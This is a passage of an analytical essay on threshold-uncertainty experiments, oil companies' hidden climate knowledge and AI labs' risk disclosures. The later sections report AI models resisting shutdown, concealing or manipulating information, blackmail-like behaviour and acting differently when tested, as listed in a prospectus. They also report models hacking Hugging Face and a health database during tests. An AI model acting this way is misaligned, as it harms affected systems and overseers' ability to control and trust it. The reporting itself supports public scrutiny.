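Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to raise, which nobody knows for the climate. Barrett's 2012 experiments with Astrid Dannenberg agreed with the theory that cooperation collapses when the threshold is uncertain, but not when only the size of the loss is uncertain. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then tested how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes for cooperation to collapse.

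The experiment's 500 students played in groups of ten, and each group played for money only once. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold was 150 chips in one treatment, and in the other four a computer drew it at random from a range centred on 150. Players announced non-binding pledges before they bought any chips.

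| Threshold, in chips | Most that one extra €1 chip could be worth to its buyer | Groups that made certain of avoiding the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The value of an extra chip explains the collapse. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of ten chips, one more chip cuts the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. That is worth €1.50 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays, so the chip is worth more than its €1 price. If the range is twenty chips wide, the same chip cuts the chance by only five points and is worth €0.80 in total. The buyer breaks even when 15 divided by the width equals 0.95, or at about 15.8 chips. If the range is narrower than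 that, the group can settle on safety because nobody gains by giving less, but if it is wider, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma.

In the 140–160 game, each player would have taken home €32 if everyone had bought 16 chips and €16 if nobody had bought any. But if everyone else buys 16, a player who skips the six expensive chips saves €6 and gives up €4.80 on average, counting both the lost payments and a 30-percentage-point rise in the chance of catastrophe. If all ten players do this, the group has only 100 chips and catastrophe is certain.

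Barrett and Dannenberg had derived the dividing line from theory, and behaviour changed where they predicted, though not completely. The six groups in the 145–155 game that did not make escape certain still had at least a 30% chance of it, and players beyond the line gave more than the zero expected from purely self-interested players.

### A longer game with a warning halfway

Governments and companies can watch one another and adjust, which players in a single round cannot do. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) therefore again used six players and ten rounds, with $40 for each player. A group that contributed less than the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Groups had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss when they knew the threshold was $120, but only a 42% chance when it could be anywhere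 between $0 and $240.

Most of that drop occurred because guaranteed safety in the uncertain game would have cost the players all their money, not because they failed to cooperate. The researchers calculated that a group acting in its common interest would have paid $106.67 in total and accepted a 44% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The real groups paid $101.40 on average, far above the $11.42 predicted for self-interested players. An unknown threshold can therefore be dangerous even for a group that cooperates well, because it makes guaranteed safety so expensive.

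In two other treatments, players learned halfway through that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to $84–$156 made no clear difference, and groups had a 38% chance of escape. This was a failure to cooperate, because paying the full $156 would have been best for the group as a whole. Narrowing the range to $108–$132 raised the chance to 61%. The increase in contributions was statistically significant, but the improvement in the chance of escape was not, with only ten groups in each treatment. Only two of the ten groups in the $108–$132 treatment reached $132, which would have guaranteed safety for $2 more per player than a fair share of $120.

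An uncertain threshold still seems to be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which groups cooperated more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was no threshold.

### An AI race for £2

Unlike the climate games, the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) rewarded players for getting ahead. It paired people recruited online, and each person played a technology company. In every round, each player chose either a safe move, which advanced their company by 1 step, or an unsafe move, which advanced it by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The company further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

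Each round also paid a small amount. If both companies played safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both played unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one played unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. At the end, a winner, but not a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% cap, for example, a winner that had played unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% chance.

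Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play more safely under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. But from the second round on, the 340 people who completed the experiment made unsafe moves about 56% of the time under both caps. Players' willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their moves either.

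The size of the prize may explain why the cap mattered so little. Two players who stay safe for nine rounds end with 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move and the other never responds, that player wins with 110.4 points. The chance of losing those points is 6.7% under the 60% cap and 10% under the 90% cap, so the expected payoff from one unsafe move is 103 or 99 points, a much smaller difference than the one between the caps.

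The researchers added the 10% cap after seeing that people did not behave as their model had predicted. Unsafe play was higher under this cap, at 64%. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in an analysis that accounted for the players' backgrounds and the influence of partners on each other.

In analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, the odds of an unsafe move were more than twice as high if the opponent had just made one. People who opened with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later. These are correlations, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, and some pairs may have been more reckless than others. In the registered analysis, which accounts for differences between pairs, the link with the opponent's last move was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

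The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After two safe moves, players who were behind were more likely to make an unsafe move, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated relationship was reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to make another.

### Language models in the same race

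Researchers could run such experiments far more cheaply if language models behaved like people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the same game. The team includes both researchers from the human study. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, and the Google models between 73% and 83%.

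OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but that does not make it a good substitute for people. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. Human players used all eleven, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences matched none of them. Most of the other models kept to a few patterns.

Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested. One reason is that a model can choose a legal move without following the game. They checked this in detail with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model outside the group of seven, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, changing the story around the game but not its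 rules also shifted the rate of unsafe moves by as much as 34 percentage points.

Qwen's mistakes are weak evidence of what stronger models understand. But the seven models differ too much for any one of them to stand in for a company's executives. The results also don't show which models are safer, since an "unsafe" move here is only a choice in a game.

### From players to companies

The participants in these experiments were students with €40 and online recruits playing for £2. Corporate boards have months to decide, lawyers to advise them and billions of dollars at stake, and they answer to investors. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 56% rate of unsafe moves, or the exact width at which cooperation failed, to boards.

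The experiments also don't test how a firm behaves when most of the damage it does falls on outsiders, as with oil companies. In the climate games, everyone who suffers from the catastrophe can also help prevent it, so the players are more like governments than oil companies. In the AI race game, a setback hurts only the winner. None of the experiments combines a race with a shared catastrophe, a situation AI labs may face.

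The reasoning about an extra chip applies better to AI labs, because it depends on incentives and not on who is playing. A lab that delays a model by three months knows roughly what it gives up by waiting, but not how much the delay reduces the chance of disaster. Climate scientists can at least give a range for some thresholds, which AI researchers can't do. For example, Barrett and Dannenberg cite evidence that the polar ice sheets passed a tipping point in the past when carbon dioxide was somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million.

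A larger loss could offset some of this uncertainty. If the poker-chip players had stood to lose €30 instead of €15, the dividing line would have moved from 15.8 chips to 31.6, and in theory groups could also have settled on safety in the 140–160 and 135–165 games. But a lab that considers only the company's value can lose no more than that value, so restraint will still seem not worthwhile if the range is wide enough.

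*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the poker-chip experiment to labs' policies on which capabilities would trigger which safeguards. The paper claims that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain, but Barrett and Dannenberg found this only for uncertainty about the location. It also attributes the collapse to players' doubts about how others will respond. Those doubts matter, but once uncertainty about the location passes the dividing line, a player gains by contributing less even if everyone else is certain to contribute.

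Mengesha proposes a public registry in which labs, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for responding if particular dangers appear. Shared plans would help parties that want to cooperate and only need reassurance. But the poker-chip players could read one another's pledges, and in the two games with the widest ranges, more than half of them gave less than they had promised. Mengesha also suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act on its own plan, which would directly reduce the incentive to cheat.

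## What fossil fuel companies knew and what they told the public

The players in those experiments all read the same instructions about the danger, but oil companies knew more about warming than most of their customers because they employed scientists to study it. Thousands of pages of industry documents are now available, so researchers can test for denial by comparing what a company's staff wrote in private with what the company told the public.

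### What the companies learned

In 1959, the physicist Edward Teller told the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's largest trade association, that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet enough to melt the ice cap and flood New York. Supran (2024) begins the historical record with this warning in *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak*, written testimony to a US Senate committee. API then commissioned its own research, and the researchers warned in one report that warming was almost certain by 2000. In *Decades of Deceit*, a review for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, Merner, Mulvey and colleagues (2025) list a 1968 report to API by the Stanford Research Institute among the key documents.

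Exxon did its own climate research. In July 1977, the company's scientist James Black briefed its Management Committee on the greenhouse effect. He showed a recently published graph projecting that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than it had been for at least 150,000 years, but he also stressed the weaknesses of climate models. A year later, Black's colleague Henry Shaw asked for a credible scientific team, partly for its "great public relations value".

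*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) reports that Exxon's research arm ran three major projects on carbon dioxide and climate from about 1979 to 1982. Staff explained in a 1980 communications plan that the research mattered to Exxon because governments might one day limit fossil fuel use. In a 1982 primer for management, Marvin Glaser estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C. He discussed "potentially catastrophic" events, such as the melting of the Antarctic ice sheet, but added that nobody yet had unambiguous evidence of warming and that it would be premature to change how people used energy.

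Exxon ended the large projects in the early 1980s amid budget cuts and kept a smaller modelling effort. Haroon Kheshgi, who joined in 1986, co-wrote 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed publications that Supran and Oreskes collected.

The research also informed business decisions. Exxon had a gas field near the Natuna Islands in the South China Sea whose gas was more than 70% carbon dioxide. Its scientists noted that venting the carbon dioxide would create the world's largest single source of it, so they modelled injecting it into the sea instead. They found that this would make about 1,000 square kilometres of water more acidic and that the carbon dioxide would escape within a decade anyway.

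That memo comes from *Assessing early oil industry awareness of the impacts of fossil fuels* (Franta, Patakota and Rutherford, 2026). The researchers used a language model to search more than 1,100 industry documents for references to coral reefs, then checked the results against the originals. They also quote a confidential Shell report, which a working group completed in 1986 and the company issued internally in 1988. Its writers thought that acidic water could cause "massive deaths of organisms" and the disappearance of whole coral islands. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, did not fully acknowledge the danger to reefs until 1996. Merner and colleagues quote another warning from the Shell report, that by the time anyone could detect warming, it might be too late to stop it.

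Some of the coral evidence is weaker. One of the five main documents is the proceedings of a 1988 conference that API co-sponsored, where government scientists discussed coral bleaching. The proceedings show what the sponsors could have learned, but not that anyone at an oil company paid attention.

The basic problem was widely known in the industry. Between 1979 and 1983, API ran a climate research task force with senior scientists and engineers from nearly every major oil company. In 1980, the Stanford scientist John Laurmann told API that warming could eventually have "globally catastrophic effects".

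### The campaign after 1988

In 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Congress that he was 99% confident that human-caused warming had begun. An Exxon strategy memo from that year recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. A 1989 memo added that the company should put more emphasis on "costs/political realities". Exxon therefore planned from the start to argue about costs while also disputing the science.

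Companies did much of the work through the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby whose members included Exxon, Mobil, Shell, BP, Chevron and API. In 1995, Mobil helped write an internal primer for the coalition that concluded that the contrarians had no convincing case against the standard account of warming. The coalition's communications plan for the same year listed "continued uncertainty of the science" as a message for the public, along with lost jobs, higher energy costs and a loss of national sovereignty. The two documents are some of the clearest evidence of denial in the record because they come from the same organisation in the same year.

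A year later, the coalition circulated a briefing in which it accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing" and wrongly alleged that the climate scientist Ben Santer had manipulated the IPCC's review process. It also spent $13 million campaigning against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for rich countries. In 1998, API and its allies drew up a plan that defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science".

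The campaign also used economic arguments. Supran cites research by Benjamin Franta on a small group of consultants whom API hired repeatedly, including Paul Bernstein and David Montgomery of Charles River Associates. According to Franta, their reports exaggerated the costs of climate policy and ignored its benefits. The industry used such reports against carbon dioxide controls in 1991, the Clinton administration's proposed energy tax in 1993 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and 1998. President Trump relied on work by the same consultants when he announced in 2017 that the US would leave the Paris climate agreement.

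### How researchers coded the documents

Supran and Oreskes set out rules for classifying whole documents, because picking single damning sentences out of thousands of pages could mislead. They collected 187 documents, including 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles that Mobil, and later ExxonMobil, published in The New York Times.

A coder first marked each relevant passage as acknowledging or doubting that people cause global warming, and then gave the document an overall position. Some doubt was reasonable at the time, so the coders excused doubts about whether the world was warming in documents up to 1990, and doubts about the human role in documents up to 1995, the years when the IPCC reached its conclusions on those questions. One researcher coded every document and the other independently coded a random sample of 36. They agreed on the overall position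 89% of the time.

| Kind of document | Total | Took a position on human-caused warming | Of these, acknowledged it | Of the total, doubted that it was solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83% | 3% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% | 19% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% | 9% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 64% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed only doubt. One from 1997 told readers that nobody yet knew how much human emissions contributed to warming.

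The 80% figure for internal documents depends heavily on the rule about reasonable doubt. Glaser's primer, for example, contains both an estimate of future warming and a statement that nobody had detected any yet. Under the rule, the second does not count as doubt because Glaser wrote it in 1982. Without the rule, only 17% of the internal documents acknowledge human-caused warming without also doubting it, while 61% do both. Exxon's staff were less certain in private than one would infer from the 80% figure, but the advertorials left out the part of their view that pointed to danger.

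The gap between the advertorials and the internal documents is also less clear on whether warming would be serious. Among advertorials that took a position, 62% expressed only doubt, while the internal documents mostly acknowledged serious effects, often alongside doubts. Supran and Oreskes call the variation across all four kinds of document significant, but differences this large would occur by chance 11% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold.

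A gap of this kind shows that a company had good evidence of a danger and told the public something else, but not that any particular executive had read the evidence and approved the advertisement. All but two of the internal documents also predate the IPCC's 1990 report, while most of the advertorials expressing doubt about climate change came later. The evidence for a gap in the late 1990s therefore comes largely from journal articles by company scientists, which contradicted advertorials from the same years.

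### How accurate Exxon's forecasts were

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, took 16 projections from 12 documents dated 1977 to 2003 and compared each with the temperatures later recorded. Company scientists had produced 12 of the 16 with models they built or ran, usually with academic partners.

A projection passed if its warming trend matched the observed trend within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) passed. If each graph or table counts once, however many scenarios it contains, ten of 12 (83%) passed. On a second test, which adjusts for how much the gases in the atmosphere actually changed, 75% passed by either count. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 academic and government projections.

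Vague forecasts pass such tests more easily, because they have wider margins of error. The researchers therefore also calculated a skill score, where 100% means a perfect forecast and a score below zero means the forecast did worse than predicting no warming. The company's projections averaged 67%, close to the 69% for the academic and government models. The forecasts that Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

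The worst forecast of the set, in Black's famous briefing, predicted too much warming and scored below zero. The best scored 99% and came from a 1985 chapter that the Exxon scientist Brian Flannery co-wrote for a US Department of Energy report. Exxon's most accurate forecast was therefore published, although few members of the public would have read it.

Company scientists also estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence on the climate. In 2004, ExxonMobil was still telling the public that scientific uncertainties limited its ability to determine the human role in climate change.

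### ExxonMobil's replies

After journalists published many of the internal documents in 2015, ExxonMobil complained of "deliberately cherry-picked statements" and invited people to read all the documents. Supran and Oreskes accepted the invitation. They included the publications on the company's list that they could obtain, and ExxonMobil itself had put 22 of their 32 internal documents online.

ExxonMobil also pointed to the more than 50 peer-reviewed articles its scientists had published since 1983 as proof that it had hidden nothing. Supran and Oreskes agree that the company did not suppress climate science and that it contributed to the field. They accuse it of misleading people who don't read journals. The median peer-reviewed publication in their collection had 21 citations, while the advertorials, which cost about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars, reached millions of readers.

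In 2020, ExxonMobil vice president Vijay Swarup published a more technical criticism in the journal that had published the original study. As Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020) reports, Swarup objected that Supran and Oreskes had compared Mobil's advertorials with Exxon's internal documents and research, although the two companies did not merge until 1999. He also complained that the researchers had examined only a tiny share of Mobil's advertorials, from a collection that Greenpeace had chosen.

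The merger point is a fair criticism of comparing 80% with 12%, because a company can't contradict itself through another company's advertisements. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, respond by citing a 1983 Mobil status report. Mobil's staff acknowledged considerable uncertainty in the report, but wrote that doubled carbon dioxide might warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C and that public concern could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. Ten years later, Mobil ran an advertorial called "Apocalypse no", dismissing predictions of catastrophe as media hype.

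Exxon also told the public something different from what it knew. In 1996, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, released a publication that called the effect of fossil fuels on the climate an "unproven theory". After Exxon merged with Mobil, the company ran an advertorial in 2000 that called climate models "unreliable".

In *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered the complaint about sampling by searching newspaper archives and examining 1,448 advertisements. Of those from 1989 to 2004, the period of the original sample, 39 took a position on human-caused warming, and 72% of these expressed only doubt. This is lower than the original 81%, but the advertisements were still far from what the company's scientists were publishing.

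Both sides had interests in the dispute. Swarup cited a critical review of the 2017 study without disclosing that ExxonMobil had paid for it. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the study, and both researchers have supported campaigns urging investors to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. But the researchers published the quotations behind their classifications, which anyone can check. They also note that Swarup challenged none of their findings about the 187 documents.

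### From doubt to risk, demand and cost

ExxonMobil's advertorials began to change in the mid-2000s. Of the 15 from 2005 onwards that acknowledged human-caused warming, 14 did so only implicitly, for example by discussing ways to cut emissions. Thirteen used the word "risk".

Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, measured the change in wording with software that finds words unusually common in one set of documents compared with another. They analyzed 180 documents, including 76 advertorials. "Risk" or "risks" appeared three times in Mobil's advertorials and 46 times in ExxonMobil's. "Demand" rose from eight uses to 32, while "global warming" fell from 21 to two. "Consumers" appeared 21 times in the advertorials and never in the internal documents.

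Supran and Oreskes argue that this language made warming sound like a possibility instead of a fact. It also presented fossil fuels as a response to consumer demand, which shifted the blame from the companies to their customers. They see a parallel with tobacco companies, which blamed smokers for smoking.

Word counts can't prove that motive. Research memos contain more chemistry than advertisements, so genre explains part of the contrast with internal documents. Comparing earlier and later advertorials gives better evidence, although a company that had sincerely accepted the science might also talk about risk.

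Some denial continued even as companies turned to arguments for delay. In 2015, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models weren't good enough. Exxon's own scientists had projected in 1982 that the difference would be 1.3°C of warming.

Bad faith is harder to show in the arguments about cost. Glaser had also warned management in 1982 that rapid cuts in energy use could severely affect the world's economies, so Exxon's public and private positions on cost were closer. The advertorials raised the objection far more often, but this was lobbying rather than denial if the company believed the argument.

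### From knowledge to admission

| What Exxon or ExxonMobil did | Year | Years after Black's briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Black briefs the Management Committee | 1977 | 0 |
| Glaser's primer describes potentially catastrophic effects | 1982 | 5 |
| An Exxon scientist co-writes an accurate forecast in a government report | 1985 | 8 |
| A strategy memo recommends emphasising uncertainty | 1988 | 11 |
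| The chief executive publicly calls the theory unproven | 1996 | 19 |
| An advertorial calls the risk of climate change widely recognised | 2002 | 25 |
| An advertorial agrees that climate change is a serious challenge, without giving a cause | 2005 | 28 |
| The chief executive tells Congress that industrial greenhouse gases are one contributor | 2010 | 33 |
| The next chief executive tells Congress that greenhouse gases "can contribute" to climate change | 2021 | 44 |

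Scientists could read Exxon's findings within about eight years of the briefing, but the advertorials gave the public little more than indirect acknowledgments. The 2005 advertorial came closest to an explicit acknowledgment, by quoting a Group of Eight statement that did not address the cause. At a hearing in 2021, 62 years after Teller warned API, Exxon's chief executive still avoided saying that people are the main cause of warming. The heads of Chevron and API gave similar answers.

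Not every company responded in the same way. In 1999, a Shell employee explained that the company did not want to be trapped in its own lies, as the tobacco companies had been. In 1998, Shell's planners had imagined a scenario in which storms struck the US east coast in 2010 and campaigners sued fossil fuel companies for ignoring their own scientists.

### Whether candour would have changed policy

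The archives contain some evidence that the industry's messages worked. In a review of its own public affairs work, Mobil (1981) cited a survey in which readers of its newspaper columns had moved towards its opinions on several energy issues. But Mobil was judging its own success, the survey predates the climate campaign, and people who chose to read the columns may have been easier to persuade. The archives also cannot show what would have happened if Exxon had published Glaser's primer as a full-page advertisement in 1982.

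The State Department told the Global Climate Coalition that President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol "in part based on input from you". This is direct evidence that the coalition influenced this decision, although officials have reasons to flatter a lobby and "in part" leaves room for other causes.

The finding that Exxon knew as much as government scientists also means that those scientists were as well informed as the company. President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers had warned about warming in 1965, and Hansen's 1988 testimony made the front pages. If the industry had been honest, opponents of climate policy would have lost one of their best arguments, and some laws might have passed years earlier. But governments would still have been tempted to free ride on each other's efforts.

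## What AI labs say about the dangers of their own products

Researchers could accuse Exxon of denial because its public statements were much less alarming than its internal research. That charge is hard to make against AI labs, whose leaders and staff have said openly that the technology could kill everyone. If the labs are hiding something, it is more likely something narrower, such as how fast their models are improving or how soon they report an accident.

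### Warnings from inside the labs

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. Signing committed them to nothing, but the statement was far more candid about the dangers of AI than Exxon's chief executive was about warming in the 1990s.

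Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reprinted posts in which he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He thought neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

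Researchers had given similar warnings when they left AI labs before, but this time colleagues who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

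These posts are good evidence of what some staff believe, but weaker evidence that they are right. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or examples of managers ignoring a warning sign. The researchers who studied Exxon, by contrast, had memos with dates and names. Hubinger's number doesn't depend on secret knowledge either. Nolan points out that machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a typical estimate of 10% for the chance of extinction or a similar disaster from losing control of AI.

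### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares to the US public, a company must publish a prospectus that lists the risks to investors. In a September draft of its prospectus, described by Reuters in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, a 2026 article carried by The Straits Times, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It told investors that its models might "resist shutdown", "conceal or manipulate information" or behave in ways "resembling blackmail". It also admitted that models may notice when they are being tested, which makes safety tests less reliable.

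Risk factors took up about 80 of the 261 main pages in Anthropic's draft prospectus, compared with 48 pages on the business itself. SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, spent about 38 of its prospectus's 277 pages on risk factors. Anthropic filed the public version of its prospectus on 26 October. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this version kept the draft's wording about existential risk. The risk section had grown to 93 of 335 pages, by the count in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

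Anthropic's risk disclosures are more unusual for their content than for their length. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the risk sections of several technology companies. Anthropic's was the longest, at 69,800 words, but Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose machines aren't expected to threaten civilisation, used 50,400. Meta used 15,600. Many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary business risks, such as losing key staff. The more unusual disclosures include a warning to investors that its models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

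Anthropic was spending much less on safety than readers of those warnings might expect. It had disclosed earlier in September that safety work received about 6% of its research computing in one sample week in July. That week may not be typical, and computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research needs a lot of staff time and few chips. But Anthropic did not include its safety spending in the draft prospectus, so investors could not check the 6% figure against a budget. It did tell them that the returns on safety spending were unclear.

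### Where the labs have said less than they knew

Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately. If he is right, they are more alarmed than they say in public, as was the case at Exxon. The gap would be much smaller than Exxon's, though, because their public statements already include the possibility of extinction.

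OpenAI made the clearest attempt to keep insiders quiet. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. After the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the terms in Vox, Altman said that he had not known about the threat to employees' equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company then dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises. Vox later published company documents signed by Altman that gave OpenAI power over the equity.

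Many companies ask departing staff not to criticise them, so these terms alone don't prove that OpenAI was hiding a danger. But they did put pressure on the people most likely to have evidence of one.

Anthropic's reports on its own models allow a more direct test, because outsiders have compared a private version with the public one. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers dangers such as models acting against human wishes and AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic gave a fuller version to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor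 of 2 overall."

METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public claim of "less than two" was therefore correct on that measure, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording left out the more dangerous possibility that the factor was two or higher. Mobil's advertorials had the same fault on a much larger scale.

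The difference matters because Anthropic's safety framework treats faster AI research as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold and judges whether it has crossed it, and it had revised the threshold since its previous risk report. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed in current models.

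METR published its own estimate of Anthropic's progress on the same day as its review. Most of the team thought that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster.

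Both of McCandlish's reasons could be sincere. A lab that worries about a race should not publish instructions for speeding it up, but withholding them also protects its profits, and outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular redaction. A legislature could get around this problem by reading the evidence in private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He also shows why the hidden data matter. Someone who saw only the released models could argue that Anthropic had made one unusual jump and otherwise kept to its old pace, but the unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain.

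METR reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither. ExxonMobil never gave outside reviewers anything like METR's access to its internal work while its doubt campaign was running, and the public learned of many of its memos only decades after staff wrote them.

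### How long the labs took to disclose accidents

OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during tests in July 2026. Outsiders had a stronger claim to know about this than about research speed. The public learned of the attack within about ten weeks, as Nolan had discussed it in Fortune by 9 September, along with unauthorised actions by Anthropic's models. By 29 September, there was also a report that an OpenAI model had breached a database of Australia's health system.

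A publication date alone does not show whether a lab was slow to disclose a breach. The delay should be measured from when the lab's staff noticed the breach, which may be well after it happened. Labs may also have limited control over the timing, because the owner of a hacked system can discover the intrusion and announce it, whereas nobody outside Exxon could have found Black's briefing that way.

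Some safety failures have no victim who could report them. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 11 months in conversations between its models and contractors, 133 million exchanges in all. No outsider was in a position to notice, so the public had to rely on the company to report the lapse.

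These delays are short compared with Exxon's, but AI changes faster than the climate. About twelve weeks passed between Anthropic's August report and METR's correction. If the company was progressing at twice its old pace, it made progress in that time that would previously have taken nearly half a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lag of months can undo an agreement to slow down.

### Candour, legal protection or marketing

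A company might warn people about its own product because it believes the warning, because its lawyers want protection, or because the warning helps sell the product. It can have more than one of these motives, and each explains some of the evidence better than the others do.

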